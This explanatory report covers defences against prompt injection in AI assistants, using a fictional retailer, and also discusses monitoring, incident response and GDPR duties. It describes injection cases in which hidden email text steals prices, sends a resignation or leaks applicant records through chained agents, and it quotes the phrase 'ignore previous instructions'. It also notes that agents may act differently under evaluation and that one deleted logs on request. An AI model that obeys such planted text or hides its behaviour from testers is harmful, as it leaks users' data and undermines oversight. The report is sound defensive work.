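OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an assistant to a customer service worker who can give out refunds and gift cards. The employer expects some customers to lie, so ordinary software limits how much any one customer can receive. OpenAI advises companies to build the same controls for the assistant that they would place on a person in the same job.

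Pellworth can start by replacing the postcode check with a lookup that refuses any order outside the signed-in customer's account. The drawback is that genuine customers who bought as guests have to enter a code from their email, and those who have lost access to that mailbox have to wait for a member of staff.

Least privilege usually means running each tool with the permissions of the person the assistant is working for. David C describes a stricter rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Pellworth wouldn't let the foundry search its files, so an assistant that has read the foundry's email shouldn't be able to search them either. This rule would have protected the pan prices, but the buyer had asked which supplier was cheapest, and the assistant can't answer that without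 reading both the foundry's offer and the current supplier's agreement.

Fixed limits reduce the loss when somebody deceives the assistant. Suppose Pellworth's payment software returns money only to the card that paid for the order, and allows each customer up to £100 of refunds every three months without a supervisor's approval. An impostor in Ana's account gains nothing from a refund, because the money goes to Ana. A dishonest customer can still collect £100 for a kettle that arrived intact. If 50 customers did this in a month, Pellworth would lose £5,000, which it can compare with the cost of having staff check every claim.

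The equivalent limit for confidential data is on where the assistant can send it. ChatGPT checks whether a web address would pass on information from the conversation. If so, it blocks the request or shows the user what it would send and asks for confirmation. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a stricter, optional setting that turns off live web browsing and several other features through which data could leave. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that pop-up windows in web page previews could get around these restrictions. OpenAI fixed this gap on 18 September 2026.

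### Separating the plan from the data

Some designs let an assistant work with an outsider's text without letting that text choose its actions. The best known is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of dividing the work between a model that plans and a model that reads. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

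Suppose Pellworth gives its internal assistant a tool for sending email. The buyer asks it to summarise the three latest emails about cast-iron pans and send the summary to her manager, Dana Cole. The planning model reads this request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It then writes a short program:

```
emails  = search_email("cast-iron pans", newest=3)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these offers", emails)
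send_email(to="Dana Cole", text=summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. The first line fetches three emails, including the foundry's, and stores them under the name `emails`, but the planning model never reads them.

The second line gives the emails to the quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return text. The foundry's hidden paragraph may well take control of this model. But the program already exists, so the paragraph can't add a line that searches for supplier agreements or sends a second email.

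Before running the third line, the interpreter checks Pellworth's policy. It has recorded where each value came from: Dana's name from the buyer's request, and the summary from the buyer's mailbox. The policy might allow the assistant to send such material only to people who may read the original emails. If Dana may read them, the interpreter sends the summary.

The foundry can still do some harm. The quarantined model might falsely report that the foundry's pans are the cheapest, and CaMeL is explicitly not designed to prevent misleading text. The summary might also contain a picture whose web address includes prices from the other two emails. CaMeL controls the call to the email tool, but Dana's email program could load the picture later, so Pellworth would still need to remove pictures from outgoing messages.

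FIDES, a Microsoft design, instead labels data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes one label for whether an outsider could have tampered with the data and another for who may read it. Anything derived from several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels. For example, if buyers and directors may read one document, and directors and accountants another, only directors may read a summary of both.

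Before each tool call, ordinary code applies rules to these labels. The assistant can take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if no untrusted text influenced the decision. It can send data only to people listed as readers on the data's label. Like CaMeL, FIDES normally hides untrusted text from the planning model. The planning model can choose to read the text, but it then needs approval for any consequential action.

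This is a problem when the right action depends on what an email contains. For example, an employee might ask the assistant to check three emails and create a calendar entry if one of them proposes a meeting. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no. An attacker could still force a false yes and cause an unwanted calendar entry, but couldn't use that answer to pass on a new instruction. The quarantined model then extracts the date and the names, and the software copies them into the calendar without showing them to the planning model.

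Neither design would have stopped the head of the warehouse from learning Tom Ashby's salary. The warehouse head is allowed to read both the budget and the newsletter, so the labels would let him read anything derived from them.

Both designs also assume that the person making the request is honest. This is reasonable for an internal assistant, although an employee can unknowingly paste an attacker's text into a request. It is wrong for a public chat window, where the customer may be the attacker. If a customer made a false claim about a stand mixer to get a refund, CaMeL would treat the request as legitimate and plan the refund.

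### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark of office, travel, banking and chat tasks, using the model GPT-4o. Without any defence, 152 attacks succeeded, but none did with FIDES and its rules switched on. The table shows how many ordinary tasks the assistant completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Setting | No defence | FIDES with its rules |
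|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 48% |

Performance on banking tasks fell sharply because many of them involve reading a file and following its instructions, such as scheduling a payment. FIDES can't distinguish a genuine instruction in a file from a planted one, so it blocks both. In other failures, the model confused the names under which FIDES had stored the hidden text. Better models make fewer such mistakes, and with OpenAI's o1 the travel score rose to 68%.

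CaMeL's reported drop in task completion is smaller. It completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant, according to Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. It also processed nearly three times as much text, which makes each task more expensive.

In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues measured a larger loss on professional tasks that several assistants carried out together. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The tasks differed from AgentDojo's, so this doesn't show that the first estimate was wrong. The smaller loss for the strongest models suggests that the loss will shrink as models improve.

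The study also found that CaMeL can fail when several assistants work together. In one test, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One assistant fetched the records from a database, a second wrote the summary and a third sent it. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the records to an outside address. CaMeL protected the first two assistants, but the second passed the hidden instruction to the third as part of the summary. The third treated the whole request as trustworthy and emailed the data to the outside address.

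Such failures were rare. Across a larger set of attacks, giving each assistant its own copy of CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Peters-Gill and colleagues then made the assistants pass instructions and data to one another separately, and no attack succeeded. This lowered the task completion rate by about three more percentage points.

### Filters, marks and training

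Other controls try to stop the model from following an attacker's instructions. They are easier to add than CaMeL because the assistant doesn't have to be redesigned, but most of them depend on a model recognising the attack.

The simplest control is to mark untrusted text, for example by putting it between special tags and telling the model to treat everything inside as data. Developers can also repeat the user's request after the untrusted text, so the model is less likely to lose track of it. Some filters block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", but David C is wary of them because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

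More sophisticated filters use a model to classify incoming text. OpenAI reports that these usually miss well-developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. Its example is an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025, which worked half the time in testing. The email read like a colleague's note about a company restructuring and said that the assistant had full authorisation to process employee profiles.

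Developers also train models on attacks. For its Atlas browser, OpenAI built an attacking model that learns by trial and error, then trained the browser's assistant to resist the attacks that worked. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one such attack, in which a user asks the assistant to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email makes it send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. Training on such cases protects every company that uses the model without restricting its permissions or features, but it covers only attacks that have already been found.

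A filter can also check the assistant's output. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of defences against an AI attacker that kept revising its attacks over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code that checked each reply before the user received it let nothing through in 15,000 attacks.

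That result is impressive, but the job was narrow. The testers had planted the secrets, and a program can recognise a known password much more easily than a confidential plan. Davis (2026) points out in *Your Sensitive Data Has Left the Chat* that most commercial filters for sensitive data look for keywords and patterns, although data is often sensitive because of its context. For example, a reply containing Ana's address is harmless when sent to Ana, but the same reply sent to anybody else is a breach.

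### Attackers that adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) retested 12 of these defences, including marking, filters and special training, using attackers that could observe how a defence responded and revise their approach. The attack success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12. The defences' designers had originally reported rates near zero for most of them, but had tested them against a fixed list of attacks. Human attackers, recruited through a competition with more than 500 participants, succeeded in every scenario they faced.

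The study assumed attackers with plenty of computing power and tested each defence separately. It therefore shows that a determined attacker can defeat these defences, but not how often an ordinary criminal would. A company that combines several defences may do better. Even so, the near-zero rates in the original papers are poor evidence of safety.

Later work mostly supports this conclusion. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested seven existing defences on a small model against both fixed and adaptive attacks, and again found that a defence chosen for its results on fixed tests can fail once the attacker adapts. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a new way to train models against hidden instructions, reports that an adaptive attack failed, but does not count this as evidence of robustness because the attacking program had mostly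 failed to learn anything.

Models have become much harder to attack since Nasr and colleagues ran their tests. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that attacks from a large public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The researchers then built a stronger attacker, a group of AI agents that share notes as they search for wording that works. It reliably got models to follow hidden instructions, including models that had seemed robust, and it did better when the agents were more capable.

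These attacks had harmless goals. In one scenario, a user booked a tutoring session, and the hidden text included an instruction to record health measurements as well. A model that follows that instruction might still refuse to steal customer records. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the safeguards that normally surround Gemini, so the results don't measure the risk in Google's products, but they show that a model can pass the existing tests and still be open to manipulation by an attacker with better tools.

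Controls outside the model have faced far fewer adaptive attacks. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a program that checks every tool call against a list of rules, with a small open-weight model. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the assistant also completed fewer tasks, 27% instead of 45%. An attack designed to get around Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, though the researchers concede that this attack may have been weak. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports no successful adaptive attacks on another such design, but its tests assumed an ideal set of rules for each task, and the rules a company writes for itself will have gaps.

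The evidence for these controls is therefore thinner than the evidence against filters and marking. In principle, however, they have the advantage that an attacker who fools the model still has to find a harmful action that the rules permit.

### Human approval

Many assistants ask a person for approval before they act. This can prevent harm that the rules don't cover, and it also catches ordinary mistakes. If the model misreads a request and proposes to refund the wrong order, the refund may satisfy every rule, but a supervisor who looks at the order will probably notice. Approval is most valuable for actions that a company can't undo, such as sending a confidential document.

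Human approval works badly when people have to give it too often. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites research on confirmation fatigue, which found that people who see frequent security prompts start to approve them without reading. Suppose Pellworth receives 300 refund claims a day and a proper check takes three minutes. Checking them all would take 15 hours a day, the work of about two full-time employees. If one supervisor has to do it alongside other work, most claims will get a few seconds. If only claims over £100 need approval, and there are 20 of those a day, checking them properly takes an hour.

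Approval also fails, even when the reviewer has plenty of time, if the attacker controls what the reviewer sees, as in Ayoub and De Ceukelaire's examples. The screen should therefore show the company's own records and mark which parts of the request came from outside.

Labels like those in FIDES can reduce the number of approvals, because the assistant has to ask only when an action breaks a rule. In tests by Kolluri and colleagues on AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, an assistant that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals for the tasks it completed, while FIDES needed about 19 for a similar number of tasks. Without approvals, the ordinary assistant could complete 24% of the tasks, compared with 50% for FIDES and 59% for an improved version that plans around the rules.

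By these figures, FIDES saves work compared with an assistant that has to ask every time. It looked worse earlier because it was compared with an assistant that could pay bills and send messages without asking anyone, which few companies would allow.

The improved version can also ask a person to approve a whole document instead of each resulting action. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the employee approves the email once and the assistant does all ten. This is convenient, but it makes that one decision much more important, because an employee who overlooks a hidden eleventh instruction approves that too.

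### Can anyone eliminate prompt injection?

Neither the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) nor the main developers expect models to become immune to prompt injection. David C, writing for the NCSC, advises companies to treat it as a risk that will remain after every precaution, and to distrust products that claim to stop it. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. He also points out that companies suffered SQL injection attacks for years before safer defaults became normal, and fears that they will repeat the experience with AI.

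David C notes that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection as the top risk to applications built on language models. According to Narisetty and colleagues, OWASP also warns that a model used to screen for attacks can itself be attacked.

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it with scams aimed at people. By March 2026 it expected a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a human worker, though such a model might be too expensive for some uses. Both can be true, because even a very careful employee sometimes falls for a scam. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind concluded in November 2026 that the threat remains even for the most robust models. Some attacks also still succeed in Anthropic's published tests of its own models.

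All these statements concern whether an attacker can mislead the model. CaMeL and FIDES are designed to stop a misled model from taking certain actions, and nothing in the official positions rules this out. David C recommends safeguards of this kind over attempts to keep malicious text away from the model. But CaMeL and FIDES protect only against actions that somebody has thought to write rules for.

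### What Pellworth would choose

Ordinary code can check refunds because Pellworth can state in advance what a legitimate refund looks like. Document search is harder to check this way because nobody can list in advance which questions employees will ask or which documents they will need.

| Use | Control | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Tools work only on the signed-in customer's orders | Impostors' lookups and refunds | Guest customers need a code; a few have to wait for staff |
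| Refunds | Money goes back to the original card | Payments to an attacker | Customers with a cancelled card need help |
| Refunds | Supervisor's approval once a customer's total passes £100 | Large and repeated false claims | About an hour of staff time a day; delays for genuine claims |
| Document search | Search runs with the employee's own permissions | Answers from files closed to that employee | Some answers are incomplete |
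| Document search | Answers appear as plain text | Theft through pictures and disguised links | No pictures or clickable links |
| Document search | Filter and marks on outside email | Cruder hidden instructions | The filter sometimes blocks a genuine email |

With these controls, the foundry's email could still distort an answer about pan prices, but plain text would remove one of the three conditions for theft, the one that is easiest to do without. The filter is the weakest control in the table, but it is cheap and will stop some careless attackers. Pellworth shouldn't treat it as a reason to give the assistant more access.

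Pellworth has no strong reason to adopt CaMeL or FIDES yet. The internal assistant can only search and answer, so these designs would have no consequential actions to control, and employees would notice the drop in completed tasks. This would change if Pellworth added the tool for sending email, because a hidden instruction could then change the recipient as well as distort an answer, and plain text would no longer keep the prices inside the company. Pellworth could restrict the tool to colleagues' addresses, which is simple and would be enough for the buyer's summary to Dana. If staff also needed the assistant to write to suppliers, a design that tracks where each piece of data came from would probably be worth adopting.

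## How do organisations test, watch and shut down their assistants?

Pellworth's controls can stop working without anyone noticing. A developer might switch off the refund limit for a test and forget to switch it back on. A company therefore has to keep checking its assistants for as long as it runs them, and decide in advance who acts when an alarm goes off.

### Keeping a register

Staff can build assistants themselves on platforms such as Copilot Studio, so a security team may not know how many the company has. A register lists them all. Pellworth's might look like this:

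| | Customer-service assistant | Internal assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer service | Head of IT |
| Most sensitive data allowed | Confidential: orders and contact details | Restricted: personnel documents, for HR staff only |

The full register also lists each assistant's tools and account. The owner is responsible for the assistant and can order a shutdown. The second row assumes that Pellworth has sorted its data into classes, such as public, internal, confidential and restricted. Somebody still has to test the limit set in that row, because a correctly labelled file can sit in an open folder, as the redundancy list did. The register shouldn't mention decoys, since many people will read it.

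The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, advises organisations to compare the register regularly with the agents actually running and to refuse access to any unlisted agent. Refusing access makes the register much more reliable, because an employee who builds an unlisted assistant will find that it can't open anything.

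Approvals also go out of date. Dave Gerry, chief executive of the security testing company Bugcrowd, told Axios that many tools companies approved long ago have since had AI switched on (*Your agents can be hacked by other agents*). Pellworth might have approved its support software in 2023, before an update added an assistant that reads every ticket. Bugcrowd benefits from such worries, but Pellworth can check for this problem with little effort by reviewing its approved software once or twice a year.

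Organisations also need to decide whether to give an assistant a new tool. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, points out that a brilliant analyst doesn't get signing rights on the treasury account, because ability and authority are separate questions that different people should answer. If Pellworth's head of IT wants to give the internal assistant a tool for sending email, the security team should test it, and the managers responsible for the data it could send should approve it. They need to consider all the assistant's tools together, because a new tool that looks harmless can supply the last of Willison's three conditions for theft.

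### Testing before launch

An internal assistant should give different employees different answers, so Pellworth has to test it under several staff roles. The testers write down the correct result of a question for each role, then ask it from a test account with that role.

| Question | Warehouse supervisor | Buyer | HR manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the night shift change? | Published rota only | Published rota only | Rota and redundancy list |
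| What do we pay for cast-iron pans? | No price | Price in the supplier agreement | No price |
| What does Tom Ashby earn? | No figure | No figure | £45,000 |

The first question would have exposed the open folder, but only if a tester had thought to ask it. A more systematic test is to put a file containing a unique nonsense phrase in every folder that should be closed, and search for the phrase from each account. This finds open folders without testers having to guess what employees will ask.

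Each test needs many runs, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If an assistant discloses a secret in 2% of runs, fifty runs have a 64% chance of revealing the problem, and 150 runs have about a 95% chance. Pellworth should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the system prompt or a tool.

The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may behave differently during evaluations. Realistic names and requests make a test harder for an agent to recognise. Checks written in ordinary code don't have this problem because they process test orders and real ones the same way.

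Pellworth's own staff know how customers are supposed to use the assistant and may test little else. Outside testers don't have that habit, and a bug bounty, like those that paid De Ceukelaire, attracts people with unusual specialities. Pellworth should give them test accounts with fictitious customers and require them to stop and report as soon as they see a real person's data, because the test itself could otherwise become a breach.

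Even good tests miss faults, so the agencies recommend launching in stages and giving the assistant more access and independence at each one. Pellworth could let staff try the customer assistant first, then offer it to 5% of customers with order lookup only, and add refunds last. A fault that the tests missed would then affect fewer people.

Under the same guidance, organisations should use such agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out both of Pellworth's assistants, because one handles home addresses and the other searches personnel documents. Few companies that have already invested in assistants will follow it that strictly. But it is a good reason for Pellworth to leave personnel documents out of the search at first, since HR staff can find them without the assistant.

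### What a useful log contains

If the foundry's email had worked and the buyer's browser had sent Pellworth's pan prices to the rival, an investigator would need four kinds of record to reconstruct the theft.

| What to record | Entry for the buyer's question | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | The buyer, signed in at the office | Whose permissions the search used |
| What the search retrieved | The supplier agreement and the foundry's email | Where the hidden instruction could have come from |
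| Which tools ran, with what arguments | Search: "best price cast-iron pans" | The assistant searched for nothing else |
| What left the company | A picture request to an unfamiliar server, with prices in the address | The rival probably has the prices |

The last entry can't come from the assistant's log, because the browser made the request. Pellworth would have to find that request in its office network records and match the times.

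Many logs record only the account that ran a tool. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an attacker misuses a trusted purchasing agent, and the audit log looks legitimate because every action appears under the agent's name. Pellworth's customer assistant has the same weakness because every lookup runs under one service account. Each log entry therefore needs to include the conversation number and the customer, if one is signed in. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, has a project that aims to link agents' actions to an identity and agents to the users they work for.

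The software should write the log, and the assistant should not be able to change it. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks an agent that installs updates to also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them. The agencies recommend that a person approve any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

Pellworth also has to review the logs, but 50,000 conversations a month are too many to read in full. An analyst who spends three minutes on each of 200 random conversations needs ten hours. If ten of the 50,000 are attacks, the sample has only about a 4% chance of including at least one. Random sampling is useful for finding common faults, such as an assistant that often forgets to ask for the postcode. To detect rare attacks, Pellworth has to rely on alarms and then use the logs to investigate.

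Organisations need to keep logs for longer than it takes to discover a problem. Meta took 44 days to discover the Instagram takeovers. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the first two weeks of evidence.

But keeping logs for a long time is also risky, because a full log contains every address and salary the assistant has disclosed. ITU Online's *Large Language Model Security* warns that an attacker who obtains logs and prompt histories may not need the model at all. Pellworth could keep full conversations for 90 days and keep a shorter version for a year, listing only accounts, order numbers, document names and tool calls. It should limit access to a few analysts and exclude the logs from the internal assistant's search. Placing a decoy conversation among the logs would help Pellworth detect anyone who browses them.

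### Treating the model as a possible insider

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), argues that companies should treat AI models like powerful employees who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control. Engineers can trace what ordinary software does to a particular piece of code, but they can't trace a model's output to particular training data or settings. Companies nevertheless give models access to their most sensitive data. A company can use a second model to check the first, but it doesn't understand the second model either.

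Nadella therefore wants companies to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". Permissions, safeguards and records should be kept outside the model, and the company should be able to find out what happened without relying on the model's account. If Pellworth asked its assistant why it had given a stranger 36 addresses, the explanation would be plausible but might have little to do with the real cause.

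The argument is persuasive because a company can limit access and keep records without first deciding whether the model has bad intentions, as it does with its staff. The comparison with employees is weaker when something goes wrong. A company can send a suspected employee home while colleagues carry on, but one model may be serving hundreds of customers at once, usually with a problem in only one conversation. The Australian Signals Directorate also observes that rules designed for people don't always work for AI agents.

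Nadella adds that a company using a model remains responsible, whatever assurances the model's provider gives. That is sound advice for Pellworth, but Microsoft is itself a provider, and customers can't fix some problems, such as EchoLeak, which only Microsoft could fix. Nadella does call for prompt disclosure when systems fail, including which controls failed, and customers would need that information to protect themselves.

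### From alarm to repair at Pellworth

When a honeypot raises an alarm, a company has to preserve the evidence, stop the misuse, cancel any exposed credentials, find out which real data the attacker reached, fix the cause and replace the decoy. Sources differ on the order of the first two steps. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists collecting evidence before shutting down the activity. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to prioritise stopping ongoing harm. Software can take both steps within a second, as long as suspending a conversation doesn't delete it.

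On Tuesday 13 October, the man who claimed to work for the courier firm asked for Judith Farrow's order. Pellworth was still relying on the system prompt to protect customers' addresses. The response might go like this:

| Time | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 19:42 | Pellworth's software | Holds Judith's record, copies the conversation and logs to separate storage, and suspends the chat |
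| 19:47 | Duty analyst | Reads the conversation and confirms that no colleague is running a test |
| 19:52 | Duty analyst | Switches off order lookup for visitors who have not signed in |
| 20:05 | Duty analyst | Checks the assistant's replies for passwords and keys, and finds none |
| 20:30 | Duty analyst | Searches older logs and finds a similar conversation from Sunday, with 22 other customers' orders |
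| 20:45 | Data protection officer | Receives a list of 58 affected customers |
| Wednesday 11:00 | Developer | Makes the lookup refuse any order outside the signed-in customer's account |
| Wednesday 15:00 | Head of security | Reviews the new tests and switches the lookup back on |
| Thursday 10:00 | Duty analyst | Replaces Judith with a new decoy |

The alarm concerned only one conversation, so the search at 20:30 is easy to forget. There were so few decoys among the orders that the lack of an alarm on Sunday was weak evidence that nothing was wrong. The analyst could find the earlier conversation because the logs linked each lookup to a conversation and showed that nobody had supplied a postcode.

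The check at 20:05 determines whether Pellworth has to change any passwords. The NHI Mgmt Group, a trade site about the accounts that programs use, recommends cancelling credentials and ending the session whenever an agent touches a decoy secret. This makes sense if the decoy is a false password, because the attacker may have taken real passwords from the same place. The man in the chat had used the service account only through the assistant and had never seen its password, so a new password would not have stopped him.

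Before the lookup is switched back on, the developer replays the man's messages many times with fictitious orders. Without a repair, he could continue with the same story on Wednesday night. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that organisations verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work.

Part of the evidence may be on another company's computers. Pellworth pays for its model, and might need the developer's records or help blocking an account. ITU Online suggests checking contracts and support channels before an incident. Atlassian was silent for ten weeks after PromptArmor's report, which shows how long a company could wait if it hasn't made these checks.

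### When automatic shutdown does more harm than waiting

The man was collecting about 2.6 addresses a minute. If the software had waited half an hour for an analyst, he could have collected another 77. Suspending his chat automatically was clearly right, because a false alarm would at worst have annoyed one customer.

If a lookup of Judith's order shut down the whole assistant, anyone who discovered the order number could take Pellworth's customer service offline by typing it into the chat. At a bank, where customers might use the assistant to block a stolen card, a shutdown could help thieves. An automatic response should therefore affect only the conversation or account that set off the alarm, unless there is evidence of wider harm.

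Such evidence might be an internal assistant that starts sending decoy documents to an outside address at three in the morning. Pellworth can't recall a document once it has left, and a few hours without the assistant at night would do little harm, so the software should switch off the email tool for everyone and wake the analyst. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends disabling tools or restricting them to read-only access, and keeping these measures reversible.

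Stopping an assistant mid-task can also cause errors. If it has paid a refund but not yet marked the order as refunded, an employee may pay the customer again. Staff can use the log of tool calls to finish or reverse the task. Nadella wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model mid-task at any time, which requires deciding who has that authority at each hour, including outside office hours.

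The *AI Incident Response Playbook*, from the security company Polygraf AI, recommends authorising containment in advance because it often means pausing a service the business depends on. Pellworth could allow the duty analyst to switch off any tool without asking, and require the owner or head of security to approve a full shutdown. It should rehearse both to find problems such as a password that only one person knows, and the rehearsal should include how customers reach a human while the chat is closed.

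### What current guidance asks for

Pellworth can draw on several sets of guidance, though none was written only for assistants like its own. OWASP (2025) worked with more than 100 experts to list the ten most critical risks to AI agents. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, covers how an organisation manages AI, and outside auditors can certify that a company meets it.

| Guidance | Main audience | What it offers Pellworth |
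|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, May 2026 | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Detailed advice on registers, staged launches, logs, human approval and response plans |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | Organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents | Ten practices, from preparation to public reporting |
| OWASP's list for agents, December 2025 | People who build and defend agents | A checklist of risks to test for |
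| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | Management duties, such as assigning responsibility, assessing risks and auditing |

The October guidance uses "super intelligence" for what most people call AI, because an executive order of 29 September requires US agencies to use that term. The guidance may apply to companies that deploy agents, but it defines a control incident as covering only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. The man in Pellworth's chat directed the assistant, so his theft falls outside that definition, although the guidance's steps for responding are still useful.

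OWASP's list deals more directly with attackers. According to Shah, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2026)*, the recommended protections include logs that nobody can alter, compulsory confirmations, behaviour monitoring and kill switches. OWASP's separate *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) is for security staff who don't know much about generative AI. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would show that Pellworth manages AI in an organised way, but not that Ana's address is safe from strangers.

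Decoys play a small part in how organisations monitor their assistants. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners make dozens of recommendations about monitoring but never mention decoys. NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes them only as an optional extra that is in none of its standard baselines. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt that catalogue to AI, with separate versions for assistants and agents. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) gives 2027 as the date for completing the series. Meanwhile, sellers are already linking decoys to AI security. Acalvio, for example, presents its decoys as a way to detect the risks on OWASP's list.

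Guidance on managing incidents is also unfinished. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on the subject in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists further work on collecting evidence and dividing responsibilities between developers, deployers and users.

### How many companies do this

In *When the Playbook Breaks*, Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026), consultants at Deloitte Italy, believe that most organisations now have an inventory of their AI systems and a policy on acceptable use, but that far fewer have worked out what to do if somebody compromises one of these tools. They give no figures for this judgement, and they advise large companies, so smaller ones are probably less prepared.

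Polygraf AI's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* cites surveys in which only 11% of organisations had any framework for governing AI agents and 22% gave agents their own identity. Both figures come from companies that sell security products and benefit from low numbers. The UK government has no such interest, but its survey also found that only a small share of businesses using AI had any policy on it. Some of the others may use AI too little to need much of a policy. But writing a policy is far easier than building a log or rehearsing a shutdown, so an even smaller share of businesses could probably respond as Pellworth did on that Tuesday evening.

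## Who is responsible when an assistant leaks data?

By Tuesday evening, Pellworth's data protection officer had a list of 58 customers whose addresses the assistant had given away. The man in the chat is to blame for the theft, but Pellworth may never find out who he is. The customers will hold Pellworth responsible, because it gave the assistant access to their orders and relied on the system prompt to protect their data.

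### Security and notice under the GDPR

The GDPR is the European Union's data protection law, and Britain kept a nearly identical version after leaving the EU. Both laws place most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. For Ana Brandt's order, the controller is Pellworth. A company that handles the data on Pellworth's behalf, as the model's developer usually does, is a processor.

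Article 32 of the GDPR requires both the controller and the processor to have security suited to the risk, taking into account the cost, the available technology and the harm a leak could do. It doesn't list controls for AI assistants or require them to prevent every breach. In December 2023, in a case about hackers who had stolen data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a successful attack doesn't in itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove it was adequate.

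Pellworth would find that hard, because ten months after David C warned that models can't reliably separate instructions from data, it was still letting a model decide whether to ask for a postcode. The missing check was also quick to add, since a developer did it the next morning.

Article 33 requires the controller to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The 72 hours start once Pellworth is reasonably certain that somebody has obtained personal data. That was at about 19:47 on Tuesday, when the analyst had read the conversation, so the notice is due by 19:47 on Friday. Pellworth can send the details in stages. It can't rule out a risk, because one of the 58 customers may have moved house to escape a violent partner. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires Pellworth to tell the customers too.

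A personal data breach can happen without an attacker. Sending the redundancy list to the warehouse supervisor was a breach because the list named six colleagues. The theft of the pan prices wasn't a personal data breach, since the prices aren't about a person, though Pellworth's agreement with the supplier may require it to keep them secret.

The European Commission wants to relax the EU's version of these rules. LexBlog (2025) explains that companies would have 96 hours to notify the regulator, and only of breaches likely to cause a high risk. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October, but the change is not yet law. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that talks in the European Parliament paused after a disagreement within its largest political group. The reform would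 not change Britain's rules.

### Meta's notice to Maine

The United States has no general federal law on breach notices, but every state has its own. These laws usually apply only to listed kinds of data, such as Social Security numbers, bank details or passwords to online accounts. In many states, a company could therefore disclose 58 names and home addresses to a stranger without having to notify anyone.

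Maine publishes the notices it receives, including Meta's notice about the Instagram takeovers, in which attackers got a support assistant to send them password reset links. Meta filed it on 5 June, five days after discovering the attacks. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 3 June.

The Maine Attorney General's short form lists the number of people affected, including 30 in Maine, and the dates when the breach began, when Meta discovered it and when Meta told consumers. Meta described the type of breach as "Other", left the field for the information acquired blank, and offered no identity theft protection. The form dates the notice to consumers 19 June, but Meta had already sent users a notice on 12 June, so it may have told people in batches.

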